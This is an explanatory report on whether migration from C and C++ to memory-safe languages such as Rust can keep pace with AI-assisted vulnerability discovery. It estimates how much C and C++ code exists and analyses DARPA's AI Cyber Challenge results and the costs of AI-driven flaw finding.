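# AI vulnerability discovery and the pace of migration to memory-safe languages

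## What is being compared, and why does the timing matter?

A memory-safety vulnerability is a flaw that lets a program read or write computer memory it should not touch. Most such flaws are in software written in C and C++, two old, fast languages still used in operating systems, web browsers, network equipment and industrial controllers. Newer languages, including Rust, Java and Go, prevent these errors through built-in rules or checks. Since 2022, several governments have urged software makers to migrate to these memory-safe languages, either by writing new code in them or by rewriting old code. Migration takes years, and AI systems have meanwhile become quick and cheap at finding the flaws still in the old code. Whether migration can end the danger in time depends on how fast flaws are found, how fast fixes reach affected computers, and how fast the old code is replaced.

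### One reading too many

Suppose a weather station's program keeps the last ten temperature readings in a list, and the next slot in memory holds the temperature that triggers a frost alarm. A programming mistake makes the program store an eleventh reading. In C, the machine counts ten slots from the start of the list and writes the reading there, over the alarm setting. No error message appears, and the station keeps running with the wrong alarm temperature, perhaps unnoticed until winter. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a similar example of a program requesting item 11, or item −1, from a list of ten.

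The slip becomes a vulnerability once an outsider controls the readings, because the outsider then chooses what lands in the neighboring memory. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes the usual route from there. An attacker feeds the program masses of odd inputs, a technique called fuzzing, until one of them crashes it. The attacker then studies the code to work out what a specially built input could do instead of causing a crash. In the worst case it hands over control of the machine. That worst case is common enough to set these flaws apart: according to *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025), attackers can use most bugs in C and C++ software to gain full control of its behavior, and only a few of the bugs in memory-safe software. (The same paper argues that compilers can take away much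 of this power without any migration.)

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of a list. The other major type of memory-safety bug is the use-after-free, in which a program returns a piece of memory to the system, keeps the old address, and later uses it even though that memory may now hold something else.

C and C++ allow both because they leave the checking to the programmer. A C list is little more than the address of its first item, and the language does not check a position against the list's length. This makes programs small, fast and predictable, but even good programmers sometimes get the checks wrong. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a flaw in the Edge browser where the programmer had written a correct check, but a later line could change the length of the text before the program copied it. Matt Miller, the Microsoft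 engineer who did most to publicize the problem, showed in his slides a memory-safety flaw that he had himself introduced into the core of Windows in 2016. Miller (2020) credits another researcher with finding it.

### What Rust does about it

Java, Go and C# have long avoided most of these errors, but they rely on a "garbage collector", which runs alongside the program and frees unused memory. That overhead is often too much for operating systems and small devices. Rust matters here because it avoids most of the same errors without a garbage collector.

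In Rust, every piece of data has exactly one owner, and its memory is freed when the owner ceases to exist. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but no borrow may outlast the owner, and ordinarily no part may change data while another part is borrowing it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks these rules. A use-after-free in ordinary Rust code therefore prevents the program from compiling, so the bug never reaches a user.

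The compiler also rejects source code that explicitly names an eleventh slot in a fixed list of ten. Often, though, the position depends on data that arrives only while the program runs. Rust stores the list's length with the list and checks the position against it at that moment, so the weather station would stop with an error. A stopped controller can be a serious fault, but the alarm setting stays intact and the outsider has not taken control of anything.

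Some tasks, such as communicating directly with hardware, require operations that the compiler cannot check. The programmer marks the code for these with the word "unsafe" and takes responsibility for its safety, much as in C. The NSA sees a benefit even here, because the marks show reviewers where memory problems could be. The marked blocks can still contain errors. Bae (2026) reported in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used an AI scanner to find several memory-safety flaws in the code that ships with Rust. A program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger some of them, because the library relied on unsafe blocks written with unjustified assumptions about other code. Rust programs can also call C libraries, which exposes them to any flaws in those libraries. Migration therefore removes most, but not all, memory-safety flaws from a body of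 code.

### Where the 70% comes from

Nearly every appeal for migration cites the statistic that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ products are memory-safety flaws. The figure comes from two original sources that counted different things.

Miller gave the Microsoft figure in a conference talk in early 2019. His slide, reproduced in a University of Waterloo lecture, covers all vulnerabilities in Microsoft products that the company addressed through a security update in each year from 2006 to 2018. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) publicized the figure that July as the share of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigns a CVE (a numbered public record) each year. This count includes vulnerabilities regardless of severity.

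The second source is Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of 912 high- or critical-severity bugs since 2015, or roughly 640, were memory-safety bugs, and that half of those were use-after-frees. All 912 affected the version that ordinary users run. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the finding to 2020.

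Both figures are shares of the vulnerabilities people found and fixed, not of the code, the attacks, or the latent vulnerabilities, which are present in running code but not yet publicly known. Latent vulnerabilities matter most for the present question, and the proportion of memory errors among them could differ. Fuzzing, for example, finds crashes more readily than missing permission checks, so it probably tilts the known flaws toward memory errors. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), a US think tank's proposal to translate open-source code into Rust with AI, also applies the number to all security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, which is more than Microsoft or Chromium measured.

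Still, other counts are similar. Miller collected figures showing that memory-safety flaws made up about 66% of flaws in Apple's iOS 12, 72% in macOS 10.14, 60% of severe flaws in Chrome and 90% of flaws in Android. Two other counts cover zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. CISA cites an analysis by Google's Project Zero team in which 67% of the zero-days of 2021 were memory-safety flaws, and in October 2024 Google estimated 75% for the CVEs used in zero-day exploits. A fair range is 60% to 90%, depending on the product, and 70% is a reasonable working value. This share doesn't measure how many flaws remain.

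### Three speeds and one window

The first speed to compare is that of vulnerability discovery, which AI has changed most. The 2026 post *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, says that AI systems find vulnerabilities in minutes to hours and that attackers weaponize them within days.

Repair is slower because maintainers must confirm the flaw and write a fix, and then the owner of every affected machine must install it. Large organizations normally take 30 to 60 days to patch, according to CERT-EU, because a careless update can take a system down. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anyone who has not yet installed the fix is then worse off than before.

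Replacing the code is by far the slowest process. CISA and its partner agencies expected the transition to require years of careful planning, and Google expects some mature C++ to remain in its systems for the foreseeable future.

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can affordably find a flaw that is still present on machines in use. It opens when finding the flaw costs less than the flaw is worth to somebody. It closes on each machine when the owner installs a patch or a replacement, or switches the machine off. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of those 27 years, few could have afforded the search. Well-funded state agencies are a partial exception, and nobody outside them knows what they had already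 found. Cheaper discovery opens the window earlier and to more people, and how long it then stays open depends on patching and migration.

### A patch and a rewrite on one time line

Patching and rewriting close the window in different ways. Suppose a library (ready-made code that many programs share) reads data from electricity meters, and its C code contains 30 latent vulnerabilities. At the 70% share, 21 of them are memory-safety flaws and 9 are other kinds, such as a missing password check.

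Suppose the maintainers only patch. Within each quarter, they learn of one memory-safety flaw, fix it, and get the fix onto users' machines. Suppose instead that they only rewrite the code in Rust. The rewrite takes 12 months, users need another 3 to install it, and one memory-safety flaw remains in an unsafe block.

| Month | Memory-safety flaws left, patching only | Memory-safety flaws left, rewriting only |
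|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 12 | 17 | 21 |
| 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 24 | 13 | 1 |
| 63 | 0 | 1 |

A patch changes only the faulty lines and leaves the other 20 flaws in place. Somebody also has to find and report the flaw before it can be patched. The rewrite removes no flaws for 15 months, then removes 20 when it is installed, including any that nobody had discovered. IFP bases its proposal on this difference between repairing flaws one at a time and removing a whole class of them. The 9 other flaws may well survive the rewrite, since a password check is just as easy to leave out in Rust, and the rewrite can introduce new mistakes.

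Whether patching or rewriting leaves less exposure depends on how fast each one goes. If one flaw present for one month counts as one flaw-month, patching leaves 693 flaw-months of exposure over the 63 months and rewriting leaves 363. But if the maintainers patch one flaw every month, perhaps because an AI system now reports them faster, they finish in month 21 with a total of 231 flaw-months, compared with 321 for the rewrite by the same date. With these numbers, the two approaches break even at about one patch every six weeks. Fast discovery can thus favor patching, provided that maintainers get the reports before attackers do, that the search finds all 21 flaws, and that nobody adds new C code with new flaws. Maintainers can also patch while they rewrite, if they have the people for both. On a machine whose owner installs no updates, all 21 flaws remain under either approach. IFP acknowledges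 this limit in its own plan, noting that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software.

### From a long-term appeal to an urgent one

The official appeals began before AI was much of a factor. On November 10, 2022, the NSA (2022) recommended that organizations use memory-safe languages when possible. In 2023 Lord made the same case on CISA's behalf in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*. That December, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand asked software makers to publish "roadmaps" for eliminating memory-safety flaws. On February 26, 2024, the White House (2024) released a report from its Office of the National Cyber Director that blamed these flaws for a series of famous attacks, from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023. The White House fact sheet, *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia,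 and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), noted that a memory-safe language is not feasible in every situation. When the NSA (2025) and CISA renewed the appeal in June 2025, they stressed that adoption does not require a complete rewrite of existing code. Google had already taken this approach with Android, writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving mature code alone.

These were arguments for a long-term investment. A slow schedule seemed tolerable as long as most latent flaws were too expensive for most attackers to find, which is now less true. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities had all dropped dramatically. Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in saying so, but public agencies have reached similar conclusions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in its assessment for the period to 2027,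 had already judged AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development "highly likely" to be the most significant AI development in cyber security (NCSC). Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reported that in May 2026 the agency's chief technology officer told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", and that the agency repeated its call for memory safety. By November, AI was also finding vulnerabilities in the small embedded computers inside connected devices, which Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, saw as a sign that critical infrastructure remains weak.

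There is less evidence that attackers have made the same shift. In testimony for a congressional hearing in June 2026, Google (2026) described criminals who had used an AI model to help discover a zero-day and build an attack on it, intended for mass use. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen, and the software's maker patched the flaw before the mass attack could begin.

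## How much C and C++ does critical infrastructure run on?

Power grids, waterworks, hospitals and phone networks run on a mix of open-source and private code. Good figures exist for much of the open-source code, since anyone can download and count it. Private code can be counted only by its owners, and there are only a few remarks by large companies and some surveys to go on, so any total is partly guesswork. Even a rough total helps, because replacing 10 billion lines needs a very different schedule from replacing 100 million.

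### The CISA count

CISA's *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), a joint study with the FBI and the Australian and Canadian cybersecurity centers, is the best-known count. The agencies started from a list of critical projects drawn up by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and found public code for 172 of them. They used a program called cloc to count each project's lines of code by language, leaving out blank lines, comments, and text and data files. They classed C, C++, assembly language and two minor languages as memory-unsafe.

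Of the 172 projects, 90 (52%) contained some memory-unsafe code. Of 315 million lines in all, 174 million (55%) were memory-unsafe.

The 52% includes projects with very little memory-unsafe code. A Python project called packaging counts because of six lines of C in a test file. Only 59 of the projects, about a third, had more than a quarter of their code in memory-unsafe languages.

The 55% is too high, because the sample includes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, four times. Besides the main version, the agencies counted a copy used for developing virtual machines and two copies adapted for embedded devices. Without those three copies, about 103 million of 240 million lines are memory-unsafe, or 43%. CISA also reported that the largest projects rely heavily on memory-unsafe languages, with a median share of 62.5% among the top ten, but four of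 those ten were versions of the kernel. If the kernel is counted once and the next three largest projects are added, the median is 48%.

Two rows of the study's project list also appear to be swapped. They show 2.2 million memory-unsafe lines for ua-parser-js, a small JavaScript library, and none for U-Boot, a C program that starts many embedded devices. Correcting the swap would not change the totals.

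Five projects account for two-thirds of the 103 million lines: the kernel, the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and the compilers LLVM and GCC. Compilers mostly run on developers' machines, where outsiders have less chance to attack them. "Critical" here means that much other software depends on a project, not that the project runs infrastructure such as power stations, so the list includes toolkits for designing web pages.

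### Safe programs on unsafe foundations

CISA also traced the dependencies (the outside code that a program relies on) of three projects written in Python or Go.

| Project | What it does | Memory-unsafe lines, project alone | Memory-unsafe lines, with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible | Configures servers | 0 | 19,000 of 693,000 |
| Distribution | Stores and delivers packaged software | 10,000 | 227,000 of 18 million |
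| Home Assistant | Controls household devices | 0 | 44,000 of 2.4 million |

The shares, between 1% and 3%, understate how much memory-unsafe code these projects depend on, because the agencies followed only the dependencies that each project declares in its own language. This left out operating system libraries, for example. The agencies noticed that one of Ansible's dependencies relies on OpenSSL, an encryption library written mainly in C, but did not count it. OpenSSL has 588,000 memory-unsafe lines in CISA's list. The standard Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, has another 629,000. Including both raises Ansible's total from 19,000 memory-unsafe lines to about 1.2 million, not counting the operating system.

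Rewriting Ansible itself would therefore not improve memory safety. The code to replace is in the layers underneath, which thousands of other programs also use.

### The kernel, a distribution and two browsers

Linux runs on servers, phones, routers and many industrial devices, so its kernel is the largest item in most counts. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a November 1, 2026 count from the news site Phoronix of 41.6 million lines, of which 31.4 million are code and the rest are comments and blanks.

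Most, but not all, of the 31.4 million lines are C. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk reports line counts by language from four counting tools run on a June 2026 version of the kernel. With cloc, the tool that CISA and Phoronix used, C files made up 19.6 million lines of code and C header files (which hold shared definitions) another 8.4 million. Most of the remainder was documentation and data, and Rust was well under 1%. If the proportions are the same, the November kernel contains about 29 million lines of C and assembly.

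That number is growing, so any plan for a rewrite has to allow for C that will be added later. CISA counted 24.7 million memory-unsafe lines in the kernel in its 2024 study, and sk's figures for the same languages add up to 28.2 million, an increase of 14% in roughly two years. *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026) counted a net gain of 181,000 lines of C in a single release. Counting comments and blank lines, the kernel doubled from about 20 million lines in 2015 to 40 million in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025).

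Most of the kernel consists of drivers, the code that operates particular hardware. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has 6.35 million lines, including comments. A good part of those lines are machine-generated lists of hardware addresses, which are constants and so leave little room for memory errors. A water utility's server probably never loads the AMD driver.

Organizations usually install a kernel as part of a distribution, which bundles it with thousands of other programs. Debian is one of the oldest and largest distributions, and many others derive from it. Debian's *Statistics* lists 1,487 million lines of source code in 38,067 packages for version 13 ("trixie"). C accounts for 505 million and C++ for 426 million, a total of 931 million lines, or 63%. The percentage is rough because the table has no rows for Rust or Go and counts XML data files as code, but neither problem affects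 the C and C++ figures. The previous version had 899 million lines of C and C++.

No machine runs all of Debian, which includes games, astronomy programs and several versions of the same compilers. A typical server has only a small fraction of the packages installed, so the 931 million is best read as a count of the code people might be running.

Browsers matter because operators now use them to view and control a good deal of equipment. CISA lists 17.7 million lines of memory-unsafe code in Chromium and 11.1 million in Firefox. Open Hub, a website that analyzes open-source projects, counts 11.7 million lines in Firefox (8.0 million of C++ and 3.7 million of C), out of 32.7 million lines of code in total. The two independent counts for Firefox differ by about 5%, which suggests that memory-unsafe code isn't hard to count when the source is public.

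### What Google and Microsoft have disclosed

Google is the most open of the large companies about its private code. Yasuda (2025), a Google engineer, estimated in the talk *Safety at Scale* that the company has on the order of one billion lines of C++, in roughly a million source files and behind about 100,000 running services. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and the talk's own title refers to hundreds of millions of lines, as does Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024). A Google white paper adds that the hundreds of millions of lines are in active use and under continuing development. A total between 300 million and one billion lines is consistent with all of these statements. At the upper end, Google would have about as much C++ as all of Debian has C and C++.

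The commonly cited figures for Microsoft are poorly sourced. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post, says Microsoft wants to eliminate a billion lines of C and C++, but that number is the blogger's paraphrase of a job advertisement, not a count that Microsoft released. Windows alone is often said to have 50 million lines. DaveM121 (2020) gave that number for Windows 10 on Microsoft's help forum, and another user replied that no credible source traced it to Microsoft and that people were extrapolating from Windows XP and Vista. A Microsoft engineer, writing in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, gave no number but wrote that C++ "still dominates after decades of development". Given the age and breadth of its products, Microsoft's total is probably in the same range as Google's, but this is an inference.

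### Embedded and industrial devices

The least visible code is in devices such as pump controllers, protective relays, infusion pumps and train brakes. Their makers rarely publish source code, so the available evidence comes from asking developers which languages they use.

*Memory-Safe Languages Offer Protection for Devices and TCO* (Rommel and Mandell, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm VDC of more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software, in industries including energy, medical devices and defense. Rust was used in 6.8% of current projects, and 14% of respondents expected to use it in three years. AdaCore, which distributes the report and calls it independent, sells tools for Ada, SPARK and Rust, the three languages the report recommends, so the report's claims about cost savings call for some caution. The low figure for Rust is more believable, since a seller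 of Rust tools gains nothing from understating it.

C and C++ also remained among the leading languages at carmakers' suppliers, according to the *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* from Perforce, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 48% of teams used Python as well, and Rust use had risen from 9% to 11% in a year.

Enterprise Security Tech covered a survey in which more than 80% of embedded software companies had already adopted memory-safe languages. This can be consistent with the other results, including VDC's 6.8%, because the 80% is a share of companies, while VDC's figure is a share of projects using one language. Python, Java and Go also count as memory-safe, alongside Rust, so a company that tests its C firmware with Python scripts has, in a sense, adopted a memory-safe language.

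None of these percentages measures the share of lines of code written in each language. A controller with two million lines of C and a new 5,000-line Rust module counts as a project that uses Rust. The surveys also don't weight answers by how many devices a company sells, so a maker of ten prototypes can count as much as a maker of ten million electricity meters.

Surveys of current projects also describe the equipment of the 2030s better than the equipment in use today. Rommel and Mandell assume that a device spends seven years in the field, and note that five to ten years or more is common. If a maker ships the same number of devices every year and each lasts seven years, the average device in service is three and a half years old, and its software is older still.

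The respondents may not know what language most of their product is written in. According to Rommel and Mandell, traditionally developed in-house code makes up less than a third of the software in a finished device. Much of the rest comes from outside suppliers and open-source projects, and developers who write the in-house code have no particular reason to check what language that software is written in.

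### Why nobody has a total

Secrecy makes it hard to measure how much C and C++ critical infrastructure runs on. CISA noted that private software would require different techniques and more work. An outsider can take apart a device's firmware and often recognize compiled C, but can't tell how many lines of source code it came from, because that information is lost in compilation.

Even if every company disclosed how much C and C++ it uses, the total would be misleading, because many products contain the same code. For example, zlib, a data compression library, has 30,000 lines of C in CISA's list. If 10,000 products each included it, a survey of products would count 300 million lines. A team translating zlib into Rust would have to translate only 30,000, but the makers of all 10,000 products would then have to adopt the new version, and their customers would have to install it. The work of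 rewriting code should therefore be estimated from unique lines, and the work of patching and replacing it from installed copies.

Copies also diverge over time. One of the embedded kernels in CISA's sample has about three million fewer memory-unsafe lines than the main one, probably because it is an older version. Fixing or rewriting part of the main kernel does not change a device maker's altered copy from years ago. How different two copies must be before they count as separate pieces of code is a matter of judgment.

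Finally, attackers can't reach many of the lines counted. CISA could find no reliable way to separate out test code, so its totals include it. Drivers for missing hardware never load, and builders often switch off features they don't need. No single correction can remove these lines from a worldwide total, however, because a driver that is unused on one server can be exposed to attackers on another. An attacker who has already broken into part of a system can also reach more code than one on the outside. The raw line count is therefore an upper limit on the exposed code, and the gap between the two varies from machine to machine.

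### An estimate in three tiers

An order-of-magnitude estimate is still possible if each line counts once, no matter how many machines run it. The easiest way to make one is to start with the code that the most products share, then widen the count in tiers, each including the one before.

**Widely shared open-source libraries contain an estimated 100 million lines of C and C++.** Twelve well-known libraries in CISA's list, including OpenSSL, zlib, SQLite, curl and the standard C library glibc, contain a total of 3.8 million memory-unsafe lines, an average of 320,000 each. The average Debian package is much smaller, with about 24,000 lines of C and C++. If 1,000 libraries are shared widely enough to matter, or about one in 38 of Debian's packages, and they average 100,000 lines, the total is 100 million. It would be 24 million at Debian's average size and 320 million at the average of the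 twelve well-known libraries. The 100 million estimate happens to match the amount of code that IFP proposes to translate. It is also close to CISA's 103 million without the duplicate kernels, but this is a coincidence, since most of CISA's lines are in kernels, browsers and compilers.

**All open-source system software contains about 1 billion lines of C and C++.** This estimate starts from Debian's 931 million lines, which include a lot of code that is not system software, such as games, and some code that is counted more than once. Debian also leaves out most of Android and many of the small operating systems used in devices. If the code that should be removed and the code that should be added are about equal, the total stays near 1 billion. If half of Debian's C and C++ is irrelevant and nothing important is missing, the total falls to about 500 million. If the relevant code outside Debian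 is as large as Debian, it rises to about 2 billion.

**All C and C++ code, including private and embedded code, comes to about 10 billion lines.** This estimate is based mostly on guesses. If ten companies worldwide have C and C++ on Google's scale, at 500 million lines each, they have 5 billion lines in total. If 5,000 smaller firms, including the device makers, have each written one million lines of their own, that adds another 5 billion. Adding the one billion lines of open-source code brings the total to 11 billion, or roughly 10 billion. If both company counts are three times too high, the total is about 4 billion, and if both are three times too low, it is about 31 billion.

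| Tier | Working value | Plausible range | Most uncertain assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared open-source libraries | 100 million lines | 24 million to 320 million | Average size of a library |
| All open-source system software | 1 billion lines | 0.5 billion to 2 billion | How much relevant code is outside Debian |
| Everything, private and embedded included | 10 billion lines | 4 billion to 31 billion | How many companies have large private codebases |

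The widest tier overstates how much C and C++ critical infrastructure needs. Google's C++ runs YouTube as well as the cloud services that a hospital might rent, and nobody has published a way to separate the two. A utility's exposure also depends on a few particular products, not on a world total.

The tiers differ as much in who can translate them as in size. Anyone with enough money can translate the shared libraries, because the source is public and the licenses generally allow it. Translating the private code requires thousands of owners to cooperate, and for some devices still in service, the company that held the source code no longer exists.

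## How fast and how cheaply does AI find vulnerabilities?

Anyone can download the billion or so lines of open-source C and C++ and search them for flaws without permission, whereas translating private code requires the owner's cooperation. The main limit on searching used to be skilled labor. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the security company Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI now takes hours to do assessments that once took several people six months.

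Fuzzing had automated part of the search for vulnerabilities before language models were used. Over eight years, OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities. Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024) then announced 26 more that were found with the help of AI, including one in OpenSSL. A language model wrote or improved the harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs into one part of a library, and an ordinary fuzzer used them to find the flaws.

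The best figures on speed and cost come from a US government competition that ended in August 2025 and from tests that Anthropic published in April 2026.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, with $29.5 million in prizes, according to *AIxCC recap* (2025). Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities without human help. Seven of 42 teams got through the semifinal in August 2024, and each won $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*, based on the organizers' database and the teams' source code. One of them led the winning team.

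The organizers planted flaws, mostly modeled on old ones, in real open-source programs. Because the flaws were new, no language model could have memorized them from its training data. The organizers also knew where every planted flaw was, so they could count the misses as well as the finds, which is impossible with vulnerabilities nobody has discovered yet.

In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had to search an entire program. In the other 32, it received a recent change and looked for flaws the change had introduced. A system earned up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that reliably triggers the flaw, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It could also earn points by judging warnings from other tools and by matching proofs with patches. Systems earned less for late answers and lost points for wrong ones. In DARPA's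 *AIxCC* (2025), Andrew Carney, who ran the competition, said patches were weighted heavily because many people were already working on automated discovery and the gap was in fixing flaws.

Every scored program came with ready-made harnesses, so the teams' systems did not have to work out how to feed it inputs, which a searcher starting from scratch would have to do.

### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

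A fuzzer starts from a sample input, changes it at random, keeps any version that reaches a new part of the program, and repeats this millions of times. Before fuzzing, the tester compiles the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Without these checks, many memory errors would go unnoticed.

Random changes work poorly on programs that accept only well-formed input. They almost never produce a valid PDF with a form inside it, or text that still makes sense after decompression. A language model can read the code, work out the expected format, and write a short script that generates valid starting inputs for the fuzzer. Six of the seven finalists used models this way.

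Five finalists also had a model search for flaws directly. Typically, it read the code, listed possible flaws, dropped the unlikely ones, and tried to build an input that would trigger each of the rest. Inputs that came close but failed still gave the fuzzer a good starting point.

The sanitizer then shows whether a suspected memory error is real. Language models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist, but no input will trigger the sanitizer for those flaws. This is a large part of why automated searches do so well on memory-safety vulnerabilities in particular. A missing password check, by contrast, causes no crash, so confirming it requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

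To patch a bug, a model diagnosed the cause of the crash and wrote a fix. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and usually the project's tests, and tried again if anything failed.

### The August 2025 final

The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney listed each team's three most-used models. Every list included at least one from OpenAI, and five of the seven included one from Anthropic, so the results do not depend on a single company's product.

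| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These figures combine the results of all the teams. FuzzingBrain, which placed fourth, reports finding 28 vulnerabilities in the final, including real ones.

Published success rates for the final differ because DARPA corrected its count of planted flaws. It first announced 70, so the 54 flaws found and 43 patched gave rates of 77% and 61%, which CyberScoop and others reported. The competition's administrator later determined that there had been only 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), in one place mistakenly describes the 68% as a share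 of the flaws identified. The systems patched 80% of those.

The 45-minute average covers only the patches that teams submitted, so it excludes flaws that nobody managed to patch. It also measures time only up to submission, before any maintainer has reviewed the fix.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C, according to DARPA. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. The systems wrote 11 patches for real flaws, all for Java and none for C, the language that matters most here.

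Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws, of which ten were in C and 12 had been patched. Judging by the short descriptions they give, only two of the ten are clearly memory-safety vulnerabilities: a buffer overflow in curl, which transfers data over networks, and another in Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. Most of the others are arithmetic overflows, deliberate aborts or memory leaks. A week of searching by seven systems thus found few new memory-safety flaws in these C programs, which qualifies the 86% figure.

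### What the search cost

The most quoted price, $152, is the average cost of one successful task, according to Carney. A success can be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning, or a correct match between these. At $152 each, the $359,000 the teams spent would have bought about 2,360 successes. Seven teams could have achieved only about 1,400 successes on the planted flaws without repeats, so the count probably includes duplicates. One system generated more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it crashed.

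Cost per distinct flaw is more useful. Dividing $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 each. Including DARPA's 18 real flaws lowers the average to about $5,000.

DARPA says the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code, so the $359,000 works out to about $6,600 per million lines. This matches the price per planted flaw only because both counts happen to be 54. The figure is a rough guide at best, because the 54 million appears to count the same code repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues list sizes for the 24 programs in the scored challenges, and these total just 9.6 million lines. Wireshark accounts for 4.9 million of them, and the organizers used it in seven challenges. On the other hand, the $359,000 paid for seven separate searches, and an attacker or a maintainer might need only one.

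| Spending counted | Lines counted | Cost per million lines |
|---|---|---|
| All seven teams, $359,000 | 54 million | $6,600 |
| All seven teams, $359,000 | 9.6 million, each program once | $37,000 |
| Winning team only, $103,000 | 9.6 million, each program once | $11,000 |
| Average team, $51,000 | 54 million | $950 |

Searching the 100 million lines in widely shared libraries once would cost about $660,000 at $6,600 per million lines, or $3.7 million at $37,000 per million. At the same rates, searching a billion lines of open-source system software once would cost about $6.6 million or $37 million. A government or a large company could pay any of these sums, and a criminal group could pay to search the few libraries that interest it.

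Cost depends on how many attempts the searcher makes at each file, so it does not rise in proportion to the number of lines. Two-thirds of the scored challenges required a search of recent changes only. The sums exclude the two years the teams spent building their systems and the labor of checking reports afterward. Most of the money, about $277,000, went to computing, and $82,000 went to language models.

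### How much the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running an ordinary fuzzer on them, without a language model, for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. Some of the C flaws were easy by design, because the organizers meant them as tests of patching.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to the language models. The 22 include eight of the ten C flaws that the fuzzer missed. This result matters more than the headline rate because OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed much of the important open-source code for years, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones that fuzzing doesn't find.

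Even so, 15 of the 22 came from challenges in which the system knew which change to look at. Nobody supplies such a hint for a latent vulnerability in old code. (An attacker who studies a newly published patch does get one.)

Many failures had little to do with the difficulty of the flaws. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and others ran out of disk space or memory on Wireshark. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. The scores therefore probably understate what the 2025 methods could do.

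The AI systems were weaker at patching. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI patching programs a proof of each planted flaw, then had two people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 38% of those patches from one program and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected patches prevented the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the software did. The winning team's system did better, with 84% of its patches accurate, but two of the top four teams were below a third. Judging whether a patch is correct still requires someone who understands the program, even though a crash is easy to confirm automatically.

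### After the competition

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, and it set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used them on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026, when the awards ended, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw on average. That average indicates what a confirmed flaw in such software was worth to a government agency, but not what it cost to find.

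More reports from this period led to confirmed bugs or fixes than the competition's patch results might suggest. FuzzingBrain later reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects written in C, C++ and Java. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36, according to OpenSSF, the industry body that now hosts the team's software.

Progress was slower among the companies that run critical infrastructure. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that red tape was the biggest limitation. Trail of Bits, which came second in the final, had to build a new system to examine medical devices because manufacturers supply compiled firmware rather than source code. Its research director, Trent Brunson, said AI has a hard time with compiled code. If that remains true, much of the private and embedded tier will be harder to search than the open-source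 tiers.

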